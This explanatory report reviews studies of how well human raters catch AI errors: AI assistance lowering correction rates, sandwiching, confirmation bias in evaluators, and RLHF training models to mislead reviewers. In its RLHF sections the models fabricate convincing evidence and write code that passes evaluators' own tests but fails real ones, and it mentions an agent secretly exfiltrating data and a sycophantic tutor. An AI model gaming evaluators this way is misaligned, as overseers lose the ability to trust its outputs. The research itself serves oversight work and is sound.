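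### How the average hid the lost corrections

Shi and colleagues call the share of all items on which the raters are right and the AI is wrong the "opportunity". It depends on how often the AI is wrong and on the raters' correction rate:

opportunity = P(AI wrong) × correction rate

overall accuracy = opportunity + P(AI right) × accuracy where the AI is right

The table compares the raters' answers with each model's own answers. The unaided raters appear twice because Sonnet and Gemini made different mistakes.

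| | Unaided, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's list of answers | Unaided, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong (correction rate) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | about 76% | about 84% | about 78% | about 89% |
| Opportunity (share of all items) | 12.7% | about 7.1% | 13.2% | about 8.0% |

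Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Unaided raters corrected 36.7% of those errors (about 500, or 12.7% of all items). With Sonnet's help, they corrected 20.6% (about 280, or about 7.1% of all items).

The lost corrections lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but raters did better on the items that Sonnet got right, which raised it by 4.8 points. The net drop was less than a point.

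With Gemini's help, raters' overall accuracy rose by two points, even though they corrected 40% fewer of Gemini's errors. They were also slightly more accurate than Gemini alone, which was right on about 63.4% of items. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the help was working.

That conclusion is correct if the raters' answer is final and every mistake is equally bad, but wrong if the raters are there to catch what the AI misses. A perfect referee would pick the right answer whenever either the raters or Sonnet gave it. This referee would be right on 78.0% of items with unaided raters (65.3% + 12.7%) but about 72.4% with assisted raters, because assisted raters repeat more of Sonnet's mistakes.

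Raters can help a lot without being very accurate. Unaided raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. The two models tended to fail on the same items, so replacing the raters with a second model would have left more errors uncorrected.

Counting every disagreement with the AI as a rejection also gives a rough estimate of d′ from the published figures. With Sonnet's list, d′ fell from about 0.38 to 0.16, so the raters became worse at telling when the AI was wrong. With Gemini's subtasks, d′ barely changed (0.41 to 0.45), and the raters mostly became less willing to disagree. These estimates combine very different tasks, and many questions had more than two possible answers, so a rater could reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

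The robot tasks are easier to interpret because the only answers are to carry out the task or refuse it. Raters' accuracy on unsafe detailed plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's list and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks, so they approved about 19% and 15% of these plans instead of 10%. They also approved more of the safe plans. In the main test set, overall accuracy on the robot tasks fell by only two points with Sonnet's help and less than one with Gemini's.

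### What the assisted raters did

Seeing several answers did little to help raters reject a wrong one. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on the deception dataset, and 16% did on the dataset of paired replies.

The raters never saw Sonnet's ranking, so they couldn't have been deferring to it, but the reasons Sonnet wrote may have conveyed its preference. In one conversation, a chatbot answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised the deception. Sonnet's list of reasons presented the second message as truthful and gave the correct reading only as something "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw the list chose the wrong answer.

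Gemini's subtasks were meant to direct raters to the parts of a question that were difficult for the AI. But on the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. For one pair of replies, the subtasks were to choose the more empathetic reply and the better one overall, and Gemini filled in the same reply for both. All three assisted raters accepted that reply, while all three unaided raters had chosen the other one. The assisted raters took between one and six minutes, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the unaided raters, so time spent on a case is a poor sign of independent judgement.

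Part of the loss came from assistants that were worse than the models used for comparison. Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when they answered the factual and cultural questions on their own, but not when they helped raters. Sonnet's list lowered raters' accuracy on the factual questions by 26.3 points, and a better assistant might have avoided much of that drop.

### How firm is the result?

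Shi and colleagues describe these results as observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that assignment was random. The groups may therefore have differed before they received any help.

This matters most for the robot tasks, where only 11 people made all the unaided judgements. Another 21 people judged with Sonnet's list and 43 with Gemini's subtasks. The unaided raters refused more of the unsafe plans and also more of the safe ones, as they would if those 11 people were unusually cautious, so caution could explain some or all of the difference.

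The fall in the correction rate across all eight datasets is harder to dismiss. When Shi and colleagues scored raters individually and gave each dataset equal weight, accuracy on items the AI got wrong was 12.6 points lower with Sonnet's list (95% interval 9.3 to 15.8) and 10.8 points lower with Gemini's subtasks (8.0 to 13.7). But these intervals account for chance differences between items, not between groups of raters.

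The researchers also caught two processing errors that would have distorted the comparison. Older data had given the unaided group about seven votes per factual question instead of three, and larger groups vote more accurately. On the cultural questions, their software had discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of how people typed them, but almost none of the answers given with Gemini's subtasks. That error had produced most of the apparent benefit of the subtasks. Anyone tracking a correction rate over time would need to keep the number of votes and the scoring rules constant.

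*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, did not find that assistance lowered the correction rate. Raters saw the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on items where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a rise that could be due to chance. These items were hard, and unaided raters got so few right that assistance could not have lowered their accuracy much. Raters still accepted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong.

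Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into subtasks, but this method got all 17 deception items in the test wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The model split the question into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues therefore had the model explain how each subtask related to the question.

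### Fact-checkers who saw evidence but no verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a form of help that avoided the loss, at least for a while. Their raters checked 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in answer to real users. Trained fact-checkers, three per sentence, provided the reference answers. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict.

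The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them (the paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the vote). Jain and colleagues ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' vote for the other 280 sentences.

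On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the vote instead of the AI's judgment gave about 30 more correct answers, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

Separate groups of raters then checked the low-confidence sentences with different amounts of help. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations did better than unaided raters where the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts reached 86% where it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Both groups saw the same quotations, so the reasoning and verdicts probably misled the raters who saw them.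 A debate format, in which the AI argued for both verdicts, neither helped nor harmed raters.

Raters still followed the AI's wrong verdicts despite warnings in several places on the display that it could be wrong, and even when offered a bonus for accurate answers. But the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar difference between evidence and explanations. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, and those who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence.

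When Jain and colleagues used votes from raters who had seen the evidence, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, higher than the AI or the raters achieved alone. This result depended on the AI being able to identify which of its answers were doubtful.

Routing worked less well on the safety tasks. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and rater-model pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than always using either the raters or the model, whichever was more accurate. One rule always chose Gemini over the unaided raters, so it missed all 418 corrections the raters could have made. Routing by confidence also never sends a human the cases where the AI is confidently wrong, and Xu and colleagues found that their model's confidence on deception tasks was no better than chance at separating its right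 answers from its wrong ones.

### When the help stopped helping

Jain and colleagues ran a third round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience. Individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. They were right on 74.1% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round.

Showing these raters the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. In the second round, raters who saw the same display had scored slightly higher than unaided raters, although that difference could have been due to chance.

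The AI and the sentences were the same as before, so the difference probably came from the raters. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so better raters could lose more correct answers by following it than weak raters, who lose little and may gain from the quotations.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of practice. People could take part in several rounds, and some had checked facts for other research teams. Less able raters may also have dropped out. But the raters' unaided accuracy improved even though some had worked with AI help in between, so there is no sign of deskilling.

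Practice may explain much of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% used votes from the first round, while the 91.3% used votes from raters who saw evidence, including people who had already taken part. In the third round, when both groups came from the same experienced pool, routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. The evidence did help in the second round, when separate groups worked with and without it over the same days.

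An organisation that tested the full display once, before introducing it, might have kept using it after it became harmful. This harm could have occurred without any fall in the accuracy of the assisted raters, so the organisation would have had to keep testing a group that worked without help to notice it.

### Tracking the correction rate

The correction rate can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. But raters can raise the correction rate simply by disagreeing with the AI more often, so an organisation should also track their accuracy on the items the AI got right.

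*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people 2 to 4 points better overall at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. But people corrected 37.7% of the AI's errors with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall improvement therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people catch mistakes.

Shi and colleagues compared separate groups, so their study can't show whether a particular person gave up a correct answer. The dermatology study can, because its physicians answered before they saw the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses a measure for such designs called relative self-reliance. It is the share of cases in which the person's final answer was still right, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. For the dermatology physicians,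 it comes to 65%.

**The choice of AI model affects the correction rate.** Unaided raters could correct about 500 of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors, or 37%. Suppose a new model fixes 700 of Sonnet's errors, including 400 of those 500, and makes no new ones. With most of the easier errors gone, the raters would correct only about 15% of the remaining 670, even though their ability hasn't changed.

For this reason, Shi and colleagues keep the model fixed when they compare types of help. An organisation monitoring its raters over several years would need two versions of the test, one with a fixed set of old AI answers to show whether the raters themselves were changing, and one with the current model's answers to show whether raters could still catch its mistakes. If the score fell only on the second, the remaining errors would probably have become too hard for the raters to see.

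Both tests should include answers that the AI gave with high confidence. If raters see only the doubtful cases, their correction rate does not cover the AI's confident errors.

**Measuring the correction rate also requires more accurate reference answers than measuring overall accuracy does.** Shi and colleagues required reference answers to be at least 90% accurate. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right, and 10% of the reference answers are wrong, independently of the AI's mistakes. The AI will appear to make 140 errors, but only 45 are real. In the other 95 cases, the AI is right and the reference answer is wrong, so a rater who correctly agrees with the AI is counted as missing an error.

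Shi and colleagues found a case like this in their data. The reference answer for one agent's work implied that nothing suspicious had happened, but the record showed the agent secretly sending data out. The reference answer appears to have been based on whether the sabotage succeeded, not whether the agent attempted it. Raters who followed the AI's correct warning would have appeared to be deferring to a mistake.

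Using AI to write the reference answers creates another problem. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns AI in education, warns of "circular validation", in which one AI checks another and gives a false sense of accuracy. Experts who write the reference answers with AI help may also accept some of the AI's errors, and a rater who catches one of those errors will then lose a point.

As AI improves, it will also become harder to collect enough of its errors. Detecting a fall in the correction rate from 36.7% to 20.6% takes about 120 AI errors in each of the two groups, by the formula used earlier for colonoscopies. When the AI is wrong on 34.7% of items, each group needs about 350 items to include that many errors. Shi and colleagues had to reject several datasets because models already did too well on them. The screening model scored 96% on one of these, which was about AI systems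 that game their tests. At a 4% error rate, each group would need about 3,000 items.

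## Experts and non-experts checking hard answers

Most of the raters in these studies were not specialists in what they judged. When such raters can no longer check an answer, an organisation can bring in experts instead. The verification gap between the two groups indicates how much the experts would add.

### The gap that GPQA measured

Rein and colleagues created GPQA (2023), a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions whose answers a capable outsider couldn't find online. People who held or were pursuing doctorates wrote the questions. A second expert in the field answered and commented on each question, the writer revised it, and another expert answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried each question with unrestricted access to the web. They spent over 30 minutes per question on average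 and could earn large bonuses for correct answers.

Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly and non-experts 34%, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Random guessing would have got 25% right. If everyone guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%.

GPQA measures the verification gap only indirectly, because both groups answered the questions instead of judging someone else's answers. But the non-experts' score shows that they could rarely have checked a solution by working out the answer themselves.

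Researchers usually test AI models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and at least two of the three non-experts got wrong. Rein and colleagues also kept some questions that one expert got wrong through a clear mistake. Choosing questions this way makes the gap between expert and non-expert accuracy wider than it would be on hard science questions in general. The benchmark catalogue LabIndex lists expert accuracy on the subset as 81.3%.

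When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists 91.7% for a Google model from November 2025 and a top score of 95.5% as of September 2026. Of its 138 entries, 65 score above 81.3%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on these questions because scores have bunched near the top.

Experts still know far more than non-experts about these questions, but they can no longer check the best models just by answering the questions themselves. If an expert's mistakes and a model's are independent, the model will be right and the expert wrong on about 18% of the questions, and the reverse will happen on about 4%, so an expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would usually be wrong. To improve on the model, the expert has to find a specific flaw in its reasoning.

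The questions are still useful for testing evaluators, because experts have already checked the answers. An organisation could show non-experts an older model's answers, or answers with errors added on purpose, and measure how many errors they catch with different kinds of help. The best model got only about nine of the 198 questions wrong, which would be too few mistakes for such a test.

### Sandwiching

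Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, so that it is "sandwiched" between them. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality results out of the model. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't code try to train a model to program as well as expert engineers could have trained it. The experts must not help. They only grade the result, which shows how much of the gap the non-experts closed:

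gap closed = (assisted non-experts − unaided non-experts) ÷ (experts − unaided non-experts)

Suppose non-experts are right 40% of the time alone and 60% with the model's help, while experts are right 80% of the time. The non-experts have closed (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or half, of the gap. But if the model alone is right 70% of the time, they would have closed three-quarters of the gap by copying every answer, and if it is right 90% of the time, copying would have closed 125%. The result therefore means little unless researchers also report the model's own accuracy.

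*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment based on this idea. Participants could question a chatbot freely before answering. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories, and gave participants five minutes, which was too short to read the whole story.

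| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap closed by people with the model | 55% | 63% |
| Gap closed by copying the best-prompted model | 26% | 41% |

People working with the model scored clearly higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task who did too well unaided to count as a non-expert. No experts took part. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of experts would score, and the one for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit. If experts would score 85% on MMLU, the participants closed 65% of the gap to the expert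 score, not 55%.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could teach them when to trust the model. Evaluators of new AI output don't get that feedback. Even with it, participants were overconfident. On MMLU questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Sandwiching works only while some people are better than the model. Cotra assumed that methods that succeed in these experiments have a good chance of still working once no one is better than the model, as long as they never relied on the experts' knowledge. One commenter on the proposal was less hopeful, because businesses have faced a similar problem for centuries. A business owner who knows little law needs a lawyer to draft a contract, and the commenter expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would get a much better contract.

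### What the evaluators already knew

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations from Bowman's experiment. On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with less accurate answers, whereas they might have led to better ones if participants had caught the model's mistakes by questioning it. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

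Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions could also explain the pattern, since people probably ask more when they are stuck. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole improvement:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

Here k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, their unaided score of 57.2% on four-option questions means they knew about 43% of the answers. With a model that is right 57.2% of the time, the strategy gives 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Participants scored 75.4% with the model. The close match may be a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that people always recognise what they know and that the model is as accurate on the remaining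 questions as it is overall.

This strategy is less useful with a better model. Its advantage over copying the model is k × (1 − m), which was about 18 percentage points in Bowman's experiment but would be about 2 points with a model that is right 95% of the time. The advantage would probably be even smaller, because a better model's remaining mistakes tend to be on questions that people don't know either. Overconfidence could also turn it into a loss. Someone who was wrongly certain about 3% of the questions would lose nearly 3 points by overruling the model on them.

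A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite, fits this account. People and AI working together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants couldn't have known the stories in advance, so prior knowledge doesn't explain their improvement. Some checked the model's answers by asking it for a quotation and then finding it in the text. This could still work with a stronger model, as long as non-experts can find and understand the evidence.

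### Two experiments on questions people couldn't answer

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and its answers were right on three-quarters of the questions.

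In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first alone and then after chatting with a model. The extended version of the paper reports that their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered it correctly, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The published averages imply that participants also gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions that the model had got right, or about 100 new errors.

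Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people evaluated the model. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer during the chat after getting the question wrong earlier. Another 12 involved other problems, such as participants apparently entering the opposite of what they meant or learning nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its responses, or did both. By this stricter count, they caught only about a fifth of its errors.

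Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%). They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Reading the arguments may therefore have made them more sceptical of the model without making them much better at telling when it was wrong.

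People had much more time in the second experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer, revised their opinion, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

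The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first of two waves of participants, those with suggestions did significantly worse. When domain experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, they thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total and were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4's answers.

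In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed" the answer and concluded that it must be correct. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

The research made evaluators more confident in answers they were supposed to reject, but some of that extra confidence may have been reasonable. Suppose that research turns up no contradiction for 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should then be 78% confident, even if the answer is wrong. To separate bias from sensible reasoning, an experiment would need another group that did the same research before seeing GPT-4's answer.

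Recchia and colleagues stress that their results provide little evidence about more sophisticated methods, such as multi-round debate, or about expert evaluators. They recommend comparing any new method with simply showing people the model's answer and its reasons. At the time, they knew of no published experiment in which a method had beaten this approach with human judges and a leading model.

### Errors in the experts' answers

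All these calculations treat the experts' answers as correct, but experts often disagree about hard questions. The GPQA experts gave a different answer from the question's writer 35% of the time. In a quarter of those cases, they later described a mistake of their own. In the rest, about 26% of all answers, the question might have been faulty, or the expert might have lacked the right knowledge or made a mistake without realising it.

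The Diamond questions are more reliable, but LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that about 8% of them may be invalid. That is about 16 questions, more than the nine that the best model got wrong. An evaluator who rejected the official answer to one of those nine might well be right. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 94%. If the estimate is right, scores above that may partly reflect skill at predicting the writers' mistakes.

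Other expert-written tests have had worse problems. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the test Humanity's Last Exam, cites an analysis in which the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the original exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. It also includes a separate set of disputed questions for others to help resolve.

FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems, shows how easily experts can miss errors in one another's work. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed every problem. When Epoch AI had experts review a random sample again, they found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

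If the sample contained as many errors as the June update addressed, the second reviewers caught only about one in eight. The true figure may be higher, because the reviews may have covered different problems or counted different kinds of error. Still, experts had reviewed every problem at least once, and some twice, before an AI-assisted review found many remaining errors. Epoch AI had people review what the AI flagged before releasing the corrections. Confirming a specific mistake is often easier than finding it, and Marro and colleagues' proposal is based on this idea.

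Replacing questions that models have mastered may become expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that questions best distinguish between models when their difficulty is near the limit of the models' ability, and that few people can write such questions. In their mathematical model, the cost rises faster and faster as AI improves, but they assume this rather than measure it.

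One alternative is to use tasks that no expert has solved but whose solutions a computer can check. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this for testing AI once experts no longer outperform the models. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 unsolved mathematical problems and required AI systems to write their solutions in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them.

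The same idea could help test evaluators. Researchers could take ordinary written proofs whose formal versions Lean had already checked, add errors to some, and measure how often mathematicians catch the errors in work they couldn't have produced themselves. However, few of the things people have to judge when they evaluate AI outputs, such as whether a plan is safe, can be written in Lean.

### Would the gap or expert disagreement give enough warning?

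As a task becomes harder, the verification gap should first widen and then shrink. The table illustrates this with invented figures for evaluators who accept or reject each output. Half of the outputs are faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column shows how often two experts would agree if their mistakes were independent.

| Difficulty of the outputs | Non-experts correct | Experts correct | Verification gap | Two experts agree |
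|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for everyone | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 96% |
| Hard for non-experts | 60% | 92% | 32 points | 85% |
| Hard for experts | 50% | 65% | 15 points | 55% |
| Too hard for anyone | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |

A widening gap between expert and non-expert accuracy is a useful warning for an organisation that relies on non-experts, because experts can still judge the outputs. A small gap can mean that both groups can judge the outputs or that neither can, so the organisation needs to track each group's accuracy as well as the difference.

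Measuring the gap precisely takes a lot of work. If experts stay at 90% while non-experts fall from 70% to 60%, an organisation would need about 500 judgements from each group before the change and 500 after. This estimate extends the formula used earlier for colonoscopies to four groups. The organisation would also need fresh outputs from the models it currently uses. GPQA's human scores date from 2023, so they can't show whether people are falling behind newer systems.

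Measuring agreement between experts doesn't require a reference answer. Agreement also falls faster than accuracy. If experts' accuracy drops from 92% to 85%, their agreement drops from about 85% to 75%. Detecting that drop in agreement takes about 210 outputs before the change and 210 after, each judged by two experts. Detecting the drop in accuracy would take about 320 judgements before and 320 after, with a reliable reference answer for every one.

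But agreement can fall for other reasons, such as badly written questions or experts from different specialties. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as the website specialists described earlier often were. Experts who consult the same AI system may agree because they all accepted the same mistake, so each expert has to judge the output alone, without AI help. Steady agreement isn't evidence that experts can still judge the outputs, though a fall in agreement is a good reason to investigate.

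Whether either warning comes early enough depends on what the organisation can do in response. On GPQA Diamond, models went from 39% to well above the experts' score in about two years. That would be enough time to move existing experts into evaluation, but far too little to train new ones if training takes ten years, as in Gan's example. By the time experts' agreement falls, hiring more of them may not help, so the organisation would have to find another way to check the work or stop relying on outputs that nobody can check.

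## Evaluators facing a model trained for their approval

How well people can judge a model's outputs also depends on how its developers trained it. Developers usually train models on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the original model until the reward model scores its outputs highly. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models that have benefited from RLHF.

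Because the reward model also learns people's mistakes, training can produce more wrong outputs that look right. Evaluators would then miss more errors without having lost any skill.

### People's judgements before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by asking people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version produced each one.

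One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that Bowman's sandwiching experiment also used. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

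In the other task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. APPS has about 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a task-specific reward model, based on human judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another with a general reward model, based on Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

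| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Catch rate, before and after | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

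Wen and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. It equals 100% minus the catch rate and is different from the false-alarm rate. They calculated it only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so easier problems can't explain the change.

The models' correctness barely changed. Approval can still rise because it depends on two kinds of mistake as well as on correctness:

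approval = correctness + wrong outputs accepted − correct outputs rejected

The evaluators' error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted plus the share that are correct but rejected. If correctness stayed the same, the published figures show how much each share changed. In programming, the first rose by about 14 percentage points, while the second hardly changed. If the evaluators had only become more lenient, they would also have rejected fewer correct programs, so the evaluators' sensitivity must have fallen.

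With the task-specific reward model, both kinds of mistake increased, by about 11 and 5 points. The error rate therefore rose by almost 16 points, leaving evaluators wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out in the approval figure, a developer who compared only approval with correctness would have seen a gap of just 6 points appear.

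Evaluators were also more confident in some of their mistakes. After the model's RLHF training, they accepted more wrong answers to the reading questions with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly in wrong programs accepted with 75% confidence. The payment rules discouraged evaluators from saying they were unsure, so these figures aren't reliable probabilities.

Less effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions with both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds). A few gullible people don't explain it either, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward.

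Both versions of the model fabricated evidence, but the evaluators' comments suggest that after RLHF the evidence was more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. The comments also suggest that programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of those in the collection. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the collection's tests, but its error was easier to find.

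### Did mistakes in the setup cause the effect?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the code and found serious problems. Their ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that neither reward model for the reading questions was given the passage, so neither could check whether an answer was correct. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions. Training could therefore reward persuasive arguments but could do little to improve correctness.

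The critics repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, they too found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

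Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often can't check a long document either. That is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that can't see the passage, but a weak one for hiding most of the passage from the model answering the questions, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

The critique does not retrain the programming model, although it reports that the setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also does not repeat the human evaluations, so the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from the models Wen and colleagues trained still stands, whatever the reason. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a panel of evaluators can detect such a change, but it does not reliably show how large the change would be after ordinary RLHF.

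### Larger models, better rewards and more time

Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and size may matter a great deal. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, before and after the tuning that follows a model's main training on human-written text. Sycophancy scores rose in every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters but fell in every model with 70 billion. These scores measure the models' behavior, not whether people catch their errors, but they make it unsafe to assume that results from small models apply to large ones.

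Better reward models should also help. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues rewarded their models only for being correct. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. But developers still use imperfect reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, includes an RLHF stage with a learned reward model and warns that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

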